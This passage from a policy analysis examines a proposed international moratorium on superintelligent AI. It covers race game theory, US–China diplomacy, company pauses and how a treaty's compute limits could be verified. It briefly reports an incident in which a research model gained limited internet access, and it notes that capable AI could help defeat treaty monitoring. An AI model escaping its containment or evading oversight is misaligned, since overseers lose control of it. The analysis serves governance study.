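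Such views can change quickly after a shock. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered proposals for nuclear control that would normally have seemed naive. AI has had no event like Hiroshima to produce a common view of the danger. The incidents of summer 2026 influenced a British prime minister, but they killed nobody and may not be enough to influence Washington or Beijing.

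The most difficult difference to overcome is how much cheating each agreement can withstand. The Chemical Weapons Convention is still worth having after Syria and Salisbury, because a few hidden shells do not change the balance of power. If the campaigners are right about superintelligence, a single hidden success would defeat the purpose of a moratorium, so it would have to work better than any treaty on Lord Hunt's list. How much better depends on how large a secret project would need to be. While it takes a vast data centre and months of work, a cheat has a good chance of being caught in time, and the nuclear precedents are encouraging. They become less encouraging as the computation required falls.

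## Bringing in other governments and the AI companies

Lord Hunt answers the fear of an arms race by saying that no nation has an interest in losing control of its own military systems. But racing could end in victory as well as disaster, so whether a government would rather stop depends on how likely it thinks each outcome is and what it expects its rivals to do.

### The race as a game

Suppose that two powers, A and B, can each halt or race. If both halt, nothing changes, and each scores 0. If one of them builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10. If the builder loses control, both lose 100. When both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Let d be the probability that the builder loses control. A's average result, weighting each outcome by its probability, is then:

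- A races alone: 10(1 − d) − 100d
- A halts alone: −10(1 − d) − 100d
- Both race: −100d, because A's chances of winning and losing cancel out

| | Result for A if d is 5% | Result for A if d is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B halts | +4.5 | −12 |
| A halts, B races | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |

At 5 per cent, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B halts, A scores 4.5 by racing and 0 by halting. If B races, A scores −5 by racing and −14.5 by halting. B reasons in the same way, so both race and end up worse off than if both had halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side can rely on the other's promise to halt, because each would gain by breaking it. A treaty would have to punish cheating heavily enough to cancel that gain.

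At 20 per cent, A still races if B races, but prefers to halt if B halts. This is an assurance game, in which neither side wants to cheat and each will halt if it is confident enough that the other has stopped.

The change comes at a risk of about 9 per cent, where 10(1 − d) equals 100d. This threshold depends on the size of the prize. If winning were worth 50 and losing were worth −50, A would want to cheat on a joint halt unless it put the risk above one in three.

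A side's willingness to halt also depends on how confident it is of winning. If A expects to win nine races out of ten and the risk is 5 per cent, racing against B gives it +2.6 instead of −5, so it would refuse even a joint halt that nobody could break. B, with a one-in-ten chance of winning, scores −12.6 and badly wants a joint halt. At a 20 per cent risk, A prefers the joint halt however sure it is of winning.

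Racing may also make the builders careless. If the risk is 20 per cent with one power racing but 30 per cent with two, A scores −30 by joining the race and −28 by staying out, so it should stop even if B doesn't.

These numbers are invented, and real governments have different estimates of the danger. If A puts it at 20 per cent and B at 5 per cent, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will probably race too. Lord Hunt therefore needs the leading powers to think the disaster is fairly likely, and to know that the others think so too.

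### Lord Browne and Lord Markham

Lord Browne of Ladyton, the former defence secretary, makes Lord Hunt's point more forcefully in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that "no one can control", and that all governments should therefore be able, in principle, to agree on a ban.

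If Lord Browne is right, d is close to 100 per cent, so there is no prize and the dilemma disappears. His conclusion follows from his premise, but it will only sway governments that accept that premise. He supports it by saying that scientists see no technical means of control. That is a good reason to think the danger is high, but it doesn't show that no such means will exist by the time anyone builds the system, and a confident government will bet that one will.

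Lord Markham, the Conservative peer who opposed a one-sided moratorium in January, bases his argument on the size of the prize. He thinks superintelligence is probably "a winner-takes-all world", so the gain from winning and the loss from losing would both be very large. He also said that serious people put the risk of catastrophe at "10% or so". A 10 per cent risk is just high enough to produce an assurance game with the smaller prize of 10, but with a prize of 50, racing alone is worth +35 and each side would cheat if it could.

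So the two peers can agree about the danger and still disagree about a ban, because they differ over how much worse extinction is than defeat. Lord Browne has the stronger argument, since even permanent victory in a war is worth far less than the survival of everyone, including the victor. But a minister who believes defeat would end the country may see little difference between defeat and extinction.

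As Lord Markham fears, halting alone while a rival races is the worst result for A at either level of risk. This is a weak objection to Lord Hunt's international halt, but a stronger one to Lord Browne's proposal that Britain prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition. However, Britain is not really A or B. If it stopped, the United States and China would still be racing each other, so a ban would not make Britain lose the race, nor would it slow the race much.

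### The United States and China

The Trump administration acts as if it thinks the danger is low and expects to win. At a high-level UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" and did not justify placing the technology under new international governance (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). President Trump had told the General Assembly much the same the day before. That month he also posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

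Trump prefers to leave restraint to the companies. In September he gathered several executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). AISI's American counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

Even so, the US has accepted that it needs to talk to China. Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in late September and agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that some people liken the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody has made clear which incidents it would be used for or what each side would tell the other.

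The name of the new forum could mislead supporters of a moratorium. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is only Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese State Council's text calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' texts. Both describe the forum's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

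A hotline is useful in an assurance game, where each side wants to stop and needs to hear that the other has stopped. It does little in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that intends to cheat can use it to give false assurances. A hotline would still be worth having whatever happens to Lord Hunt's proposal, because it could prevent an accident from turning into a war, for example if one country's AI agents attacked the other's networks without orders.

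China sounds much more willing to cooperate than the United States. At the Security Council, it called for shared global governance of AI while the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). A few days later, China called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). In 2025, it had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

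None of this is an offer to halt. China has reason to welcome restraint on the United States, which is ahead, but less reason to accept a halt that would keep China behind. It could want common rules, more access to American chips and a say in any new institution, and still intend to catch up. Nobody will know how far China would go until the United States makes an offer, and the current administration shows no sign of making one.

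### A ban in Congress

On the day of the Security Council meeting, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented an American bill to ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The ban would be permanent, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems below that level until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy them.

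Sanders and Casar separate three regimes that Lord Hunt's article conflates. They would prohibit superintelligence, temporarily halt the models just short of it, and require approval once the rules exist. This arrangement would be a reasonable starting point for a British minister who wanted to turn the article into policy, though their definition has the same weaknesses as the others.

Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, said that the "most likely outcome" of the present path was an existential catastrophe. But Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it.

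Sanders accepts that an American ban would not be enough, and that avoiding the most dangerous forms of AI would ultimately require cooperation with China. Like Lord Hunt, he cites the agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev. A future administration might take up the idea, since the bill's supporters include the progressive wing of a party that could win the presidency in 2028. The demand also has support on the right. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, signed the Statement on Superintelligence and appeared with Sanders at an AI conference in September. The drawback for Lord Hunt is that a new president would not take office until January 2029.

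### Europe, India and the New Delhi summit

The European Union has gone furthest in binding AI developers by law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must then assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

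The Commission therefore has something like the "power to stop" that British MPs found the UK lacked. But that power covers only the European market, so a company in California could keep a dangerous model out of Europe and go on using it for research. The Act also sets no limit on how capable a model may be, so the EU has chosen supervision rather than a moratorium.

India's national guidelines on AI, published in November 2025, include the principle of "innovation over restraint", and India used the New Delhi summit to press for wider access to computing power and to the benefits of AI. It has no company at the frontier, so a moratorium would have little direct effect on it. But India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it objected to a permanent division between countries that were allowed nuclear weapons and those that were not. A moratorium that left the most capable models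 in American and Chinese hands would invite the same objection.

Lord Hunt had hoped that policymakers at the New Delhi summit would take note of the call for a prohibition, but they did not act on it. The summit ended with a voluntary declaration endorsed by more than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain. It covers access to AI, skills, energy efficiency and economic growth, but does not mention superintelligence or a pause. Its passage on security favours voluntary measures led by industry.

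This declaration drew broad support because it required nothing of its signatories. The United States and Britain could both sign it, though they had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier. Burnham faces the same trade-off with his Manchester Compact in 2027, because fewer of the important countries will sign a text that requires more of them.

### The United Nations and the Paris Call

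By the autumn the mood had changed, partly because the companies were asking for rules. Sam Altman told the Security Council in September that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Amodei proposed starting with ways for states to assess what frontier models can do and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises all three speeches.

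Under Altman's rule, nobody should be building much more capable models yet if AISI's directors were right in November about the limits of present safety techniques. Altman did not draw that conclusion in New York or say who should judge the evidence. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the same meeting that governments could not ignore the executives "because they are right", and promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20.

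Emmanuel Macron, the French president, gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents as a structured framework for cooperation. Signatories commit to developing common methods for evaluating frontier models, publishing non-sensitive findings and warning one another about serious incidents. The text lists loss of control among the risks.

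For anyone who wants a halt, the most useful commitment is the developers' promise of "fail-safe mechanisms" that can restrict, pause or stop their models, including during training and internal use, the stage at which the accidents of 2026 happened. But the Call lets each developer decide when to use these mechanisms. It sets no shared limit on risk, and outside evaluation applies only "where appropriate". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak.

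The published lists of signatories disagree, including on whether Britain signed. Stanciuc counts six states and ten companies, without Britain. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which gives the full text, lists nine states and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably more reliable, because the Dutch government signed the declaration. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither, although Bessent took part in the discussion.

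Two weeks later, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He wanted openness about near misses as well as serious incidents (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that the makers of AI should be as accountable as those of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, and called for common baselines for frontier systems (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

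Guterres cannot enforce his deadline. The United States, which has a veto in the Security Council, had already rejected new global governance there. The deadline also falls at almost the same time as Burnham's, so the two efforts could reinforce each other or compete for the same diplomats.

The Barbados summit also showed what poorer countries might ask for in return. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants wanted both help to keep frontier models under human control and shared regional pools of the chips that AI runs on. Lord Hunt's article offers other countries only safety, but a moratorium could meet both requests if it left specialised and existing AI alone and gave its members better access to them. In the game, that would raise the value of a joint halt above zero and make cheating less attractive.

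### What the companies have done

Accounts of what Demis Hassabis said at Davos differ. Hunt wrote in his article that Hassabis would advocate a pause "if other companies and countries would follow suit", which would allow one company to pause first. In the January debate, Baroness Foster said he would support one "if every other country and company agreed to do so". That condition is stricter, because if every company must agree in advance, a single refusal releases all the rest.

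Either way, Hassabis was describing an assurance game, in which he prefers a joint halt to a race, and a race to halting alone. A chief executive gives up nothing by saying this, because a joint halt is so unlikely, but he does commit himself to supporting a government that manages to arrange one.

Since Lord Hunt wrote, two of the companies have stopped some of their work.

| Step | What stops | For how long | Who decides when it resumes |
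|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Progress beyond each agreed level | Until adequate safeguards exist | Not settled |
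| Lord Hunt's moratorium | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | Governments |

OpenAI's pauses were meant to fix safety problems. Axios reported the first on 18 August, when the company was about to rewrite its safety rules after the summer's incidents. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the second, when the company stopped work on its strongest models to deal with a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These were responsible steps, but the company intended to restart throughout, and it did so after eleven days.

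Anthropic's delay is closer to what Lord Hunt wants, because no accident prompted it. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and he did not make the delay depend on anyone else. In January he had called a general halt untenable, so his willingness to stop alone, even briefly, is a change. But the pause covers only one training run, and smaller experiments continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

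That estimate is the best argument for Lord Hunt's view that governments must act. A company could withstand a pause of a few weeks. If it paused for long enough to matter, it would lose customers, staff and investors while its competitors carried on and still reached the dangerous capabilities. In the game, a company should halt alone only if its own participation adds a lot to the danger, and a company with several rivals close behind can tell itself that it adds very little.

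Altman and Greg Brockman tried to answer this by proposing agreed limits on the day of Amodei's announcement. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Of all the companies' ideas, their proposal is the most like a moratorium, since work would stop at each limit until somebody had shown that going further was safe. But the developers would set the limits, and further progress would be allowed at first, whereas Lord Hunt would forbid it from the start.

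A voluntary agreement would also not hold for long if Meta, Nvidia and the Chinese companies stayed out of it. The heads of Meta and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times. Competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law. They would probably need a government's permission to keep such a promise, and a government's help to impose it on everyone else.

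So Lord Hunt was too pessimistic about whether companies would ever stop, but he was right that their stopping would not be enough. Two of the leading developers have now publicly asked governments for rules, which removes the easiest objection a minister could have made in February, that the industry would never accept them.

### Britain's possible routes

Burnham has made control of AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency. The G20 has the right members, including the United States, China, India and the EU, and the country in the chair sets the agenda. But it decides by consensus, and Trump will still be president when the leaders meet in November 2027. Baroness Neville-Jones told the Lords that a moratorium was impossible in the short term for this reason. Kratsios objected specifically to new governance structures, so Britain could improve its chances by asking for things that need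 no new global body, such as reporting incidents and recognising one another's safety tests, though these would not bring about a halt.

A coalition of willing states could move faster and demand more. Lord Browne favours this route, as did the MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham in September. Even without the United States and China, the coalition could have more influence than its members' AI industries suggest. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies many of the materials. Both governments appear on the Dutch list of signatories to the Paris Call. If they made sales conditional on safety rules, they could slow the whole AI industry.

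They are very unlikely to do so against Washington's wishes. Both rely on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts covered by US export law. A coalition is more likely to be useful for writing and testing the rules, so that a text is ready if a shock or an election changes minds in Washington.

According to Lord Wood's answer in September, Britain also chairs the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the EU and France. China was not a founding member. The United States has stayed in the network while refusing almost everything else, because the network works on testing methods and has no power to halt AI development.

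The outcome of the game depends on how dangerous the systems are, and the network could help to settle that. Some of its experts may already favour a halt. Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, has said that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet, and that the world "should try hard to realise that plan", as Alex Sobel quotes him in PoliticsHome. But measuring capabilities can also add to the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. In its model, the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, since a team that knows it is only just behind has more reason to cut corners. The network would do better to share evidence about failures of control than rankings of whose model is strongest.

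Only a deal between the United States and China could deliver what Lord Hunt asks for, and it is the route Britain controls least. Burnham has offered to be an honest broker, but the two powers now have their own dialogue and do not need an intermediary. China also has little reason to see Britain as neutral, because Britain works closely with American intelligence. Evidence that each side could check for itself would be more welcome than mediation. The UN's scientific panel on AI is a better channel for getting that evidence to China than a network led by Britain. Bengio co-chairs the panel, which is meant to give every country the same facts.

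Britain can pursue all four routes at once, and ministers have begun to. But they risk measuring success by the number of signatures. A modest deal that led American and Chinese officials to agree on how great the danger is would do more for a moratorium than a strict one that neither country joined.

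## Checking that the agreement is kept

Lord Hunt does not say in his article how anyone would check that countries were keeping to a moratorium. In the January debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Tarassenko called a moratorium unenforceable, and Lord Markham thought superintelligence would be "much easier to hide" than uranium enrichment.

The objection is stronger than either peer had time to show. Enriched uranium is a radioactive material that inspectors can weigh, and it leaves traces on walls and clothing. A finished AI model is a computer file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it in hours, so destroying one copy does not prove that no others remain. Data centres give off heat, but so do many other buildings, and a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work overnight. Better training methods begin as ideas, which do not require a facility that inspectors could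 visit.

Supporters of a treaty reply that creating a model is much harder than copying one. A new frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and those chips come from very few factories. Enrichment is also easier to hide than Lord Markham suggested. Iran built a plant inside a mountain near Qom, and the world learned of it only in 2009. But the argument about chips holds only while nobody has trained a dangerous model and training one still takes a lot of hardware.

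### A draft treaty, step by step

The most detailed answer is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who presented it to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as an example of what the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead it, and a technical body would run it from day to day. The draft measures computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and converts other chips to that unit.

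Each member government would first have 120 days to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, bring it into a declared site and register the chips' types, locations and serial numbers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips but need approval to move them. To find undeclared clusters, governments could check satellite images, electricity records and sales records, and interview the technicians who build data centres. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting is no substitute for outside checks.

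Inspectors would then follow new chips from the factory to a registered site. This is practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and three firms make the special memory those chips need. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty.

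Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would monitor the registered sites continuously. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that inspectors check a building's design to make sure it has no hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Operators would declare every job, and inspectors would rerun some to check that the results matched. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slowing the connections between chips can prevent most training while still allowing finished models to run. Medium-sized training runs would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing,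 the owner would have to switch them off.

The treaty would also ban some research, including work on more efficient AI chips, better ways to train general-purpose AI, and training methods that evade monitoring. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

Whistleblowers could report breaches anonymously. The treaty would cancel any contract that forbade them to speak, and members would offer asylum to them and their families.

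A member that suspected a breach could ask for a challenge inspection, and inspectors would have to get access to the site within 24 hours of approval. A government accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The treaty's council could then demand more monitoring, require the government to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had not joined. The draft justifies this as self-defence, but many international lawyers would reject that argument unless an attack was imminent.

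### What works today

Governments could begin several of these steps now, but they would have to rely on people at first because the automatic tools are unfinished.

| Task | Methods available now | Methods still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | Satellite images, electricity and sales records | Reliable detection of small sites |
| Tracking new chips | Factory inspections and serial numbers | Chips that report their own location and resist tampering |
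| Watching registered sites | Resident inspectors, cameras, seals | Remote monitoring secure enough to replace inspectors |
| Checking what chips do | Switching them off, slower connections, power measurements | Tamper-proof monitors on chips, mathematical proof of what a chip trained |
| Policing research | Interviews, auditors, rewards for whistleblowers | AI that reviews code reliably |
| Stopping a breach | Sanctions, sabotage, force | A remote off switch that every member trusts |

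Monitors built into chips would make the system less intrusive. A 2024 report estimated that it would take two to five years to make the monitors secure against a state trying to cheat undetected. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress and kept the same estimate.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals for checking AI agreements. They found that most of the ideas concern chips inspectors already know about. They expect these checks to work because inspectors can cut the power if all else fails, but they think the search for hidden sites would fail first.

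### A worked example

The draft treaty forbids any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Suppose that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. A run at the limit would then take

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds

A single chip would need 79 years, a hundred chips about 290 days, and a thousand about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most that anyone could own without registering them, would need five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for sixteen chips because they assume better use of the chips and less precise arithmetic, which runs faster.

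If better methods made training ten times as efficient, a model that used to need 10^24 operations would need only 10^23. A hundred chips could then train it in 29 days, and sixteen could do it in six months. A developer could legally build a model that would once have taken 10^25 operations. To block the same models as before, officials would have to cut the limit to 10^23 and require people to register clusters as small as two chips. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a tenfold gain takes just over two years.

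### How large a hidden project could be

The next table extends the example to larger sites and adds a limit of 10^27, which ControlAI's Andrea Miotti proposed with colleagues in 2025. The last column draws on evidence Koopmanschap and Barten collected about what people outside a site could notice.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
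| 100 | 290 days | 790 years | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Unusually large cooling towers for the building's size |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days | A very large site and power supply |

Satellites can usually find a site of 10,000 chips if nobody is trying to hide it. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, which is roughly what 10,000 H100s need. It missed all four smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their 10,000 figure depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

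Deliberate concealment would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They also estimate that no hidden cluster could have more than roughly a million chips, because researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and could probably trace all but about a million of the rest.

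Lord Markham is therefore partly right. Inspectors could enforce a limit of 10^27 operations fairly well by looking for large buildings, because a secret project would need about 100,000 chips for most of a year. They could not enforce a limit of 10^24 that way, because a site too small for satellites to recognise could exceed it in a month. But the higher limit is less useful. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each, so a limit of 10^27 would not have stopped them.

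A hidden site of 10,000 chips could carry out about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, enough to train a model on the scale of those Claude models. The project would also need chips for experiments and probably hundreds of skilled staff, any of whom might report it, though a large state might still manage to keep it secret.

### Chips already sold

A government could most easily build a hidden site with chips it already has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls that total an unanswered question.

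The Chinese government could find and declare smuggled chips, but American officials would have no reliable total to compare with its register. If China left out 10,000 of the 660,000 smuggled chips, only 1.5 per cent, it would have enough for the secret project described above. Chinese owners would also be reluctant to admit that they had bought chips in breach of American export law, so a treaty would probably need to offer them an amnesty.

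*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Tracking would work better for new chips than for old ones, but AI chips typically last only a few years, so the hidden stock would wear out if no new chips escaped. In the meantime, better training methods would make each remaining chip more useful. If they brought a threefold gain each year, then after three years a thousand hidden chips could do work that would have needed 27,000 at the start. The treaty's limits on hardware therefore depend on it also restricting research into these methods.

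In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) says that training spread over many small sites would further strain the register. Rahman's proposed remedies include chip tracking, forensic accounting and rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

### Gains made after training

Developers can also make an existing model more capable. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations. Many of them were free to download, and no treaty could recall those copies. The draft would instead forbid training an older model further with more than 10^23 operations. In the worked example, a thousand chips would reach this lower limit in three days, so it would be even harder to police.

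Users can make a model more capable without further training by giving it better instructions, connecting it to other software or letting it reason for longer before it answers. The draft's limits on training don't cover these methods, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan relies heavily on capability continuing to depend on large training runs.

The draft's biggest problem is that the models now in use can do AI research. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a data centre is training a new model, but it would be much harder to tell whether an existing model is answering ordinary questions or designing its successor. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this didn't matter much yet, because that August's models did not seem capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially. A year later, AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research. The drafters had warned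 that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited.

A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore need either much closer monitoring of everyday AI use or a ban on running the most capable existing models. Companies and their customers would resist both. Very capable AI might also help a cheat defeat the monitoring, a problem Scher and Thiergart think may be very difficult to solve.

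### Policing research

Researchers can test many new ideas with very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known technique could find every cluster of that size.

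Controls on research would therefore have to focus on people. Scher lists 28 possible measures, some of which are not ready for use and some of which may be undesirable. They include search warrants, undercover operations, inspectors based permanently at AI companies, monitoring software on researchers' work computers and official review of papers before publication. The list also includes lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Some of the less intrusive measures, such as rewarding whistleblowers, have a good record elsewhere. America's financial regulator gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

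Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI research, so governments could plausibly keep track of most of them. Scher expects a criminal ban to cut effort on this research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take at least twenty years instead of two. Even a ban that some researchers evaded would then be useful, because it would give negotiators time to adjust the limits.

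That calculation assumes that people do the research. Scher notes that AI systems are "trivially copyable" and harder to detect than human researchers. A secret project with a good enough model could replace many of the staff who might otherwise inform on it. But governments could monitor AI systems closely without violating anyone's privacy.

The draft treaty would intrude seriously on people's freedom. It forbids teaching or publishing prohibited research, lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers in other countries, and would have governments watch where those researchers work. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse such powers, but reply that an uncontrolled race could leave a handful of people in charge of superintelligence, which would be a far greater threat to freedom. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it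 is decades away, scientists would lose some freedom now to prevent a distant danger. Courts and parliaments would need to oversee the controls, but the draft leaves most of those safeguards for later.

### Secrecy and open defiance

Inspectors would have most trouble at the large data centres run by armed forces and intelligence agencies, which use them for legitimate work and do not want foreigners inside. The draft treaty allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, which might persuade the great powers to join, but a government that wanted to train a forbidden model would be most likely to do it at one of those sites.

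The rule on challenge inspections has a worse flaw. Every member of the treaty's council must approve an inspection. At first the council would consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled this rule, gives the inspected country no right to refuse. The drafters should follow it more closely, since the United States and China are the two countries that most need inspecting.

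A member could also break the treaty openly, for example by expelling the inspectors from a registered site of 100,000 chips. In the worked example, that site could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Sanctions would take much longer to work, and neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war. A remote off switch might work in time, but nobody has yet built one that both governments would trust. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which would force a government that broke the treaty to spend perhaps a decade rebuilding. They decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

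Between the two great powers, the most believable penalty is that the other side would start racing again. The two-power game used earlier to describe the race gives an idea of how good the checks would need to be. At a 5 per cent risk of losing control, a country scores +4.5 if it races while its rival halts, 0 if both halt and −5 if both race. Let p be the probability that the rival discovers the cheating early enough to rejoin the race on equal terms. The cheat's average result is then

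4.5(1 − p) − 5p

This falls below zero when p is more than about 47 per cent, so inspectors who caught slightly over half of all cheats in time would deter a government that thought this way. If winning were worth 50 instead of 10, they would have to catch about 90 per cent. If the risk were 20 per cent and winning were still worth 10, inspectors would only need to reassure each side that the other had stopped.

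The scores are invented, but they suggest that Lord Tarassenko's objection sets too high a standard. A treaty can deter most cheating without detecting all of it. Deterrence would still fail against a government that was certain it could control superintelligence or expected to win everything by building it.

### What Britain could contribute

Britain has few of the chips that a treaty would count, but it has expertise where verification methods are least developed. A treaty's technical body would need AISI's testing skills to judge how dangerous models of a given size had become, and so when to lower the limits. The international testing network that AISI coordinates could agree on tests before a treaty is in place.

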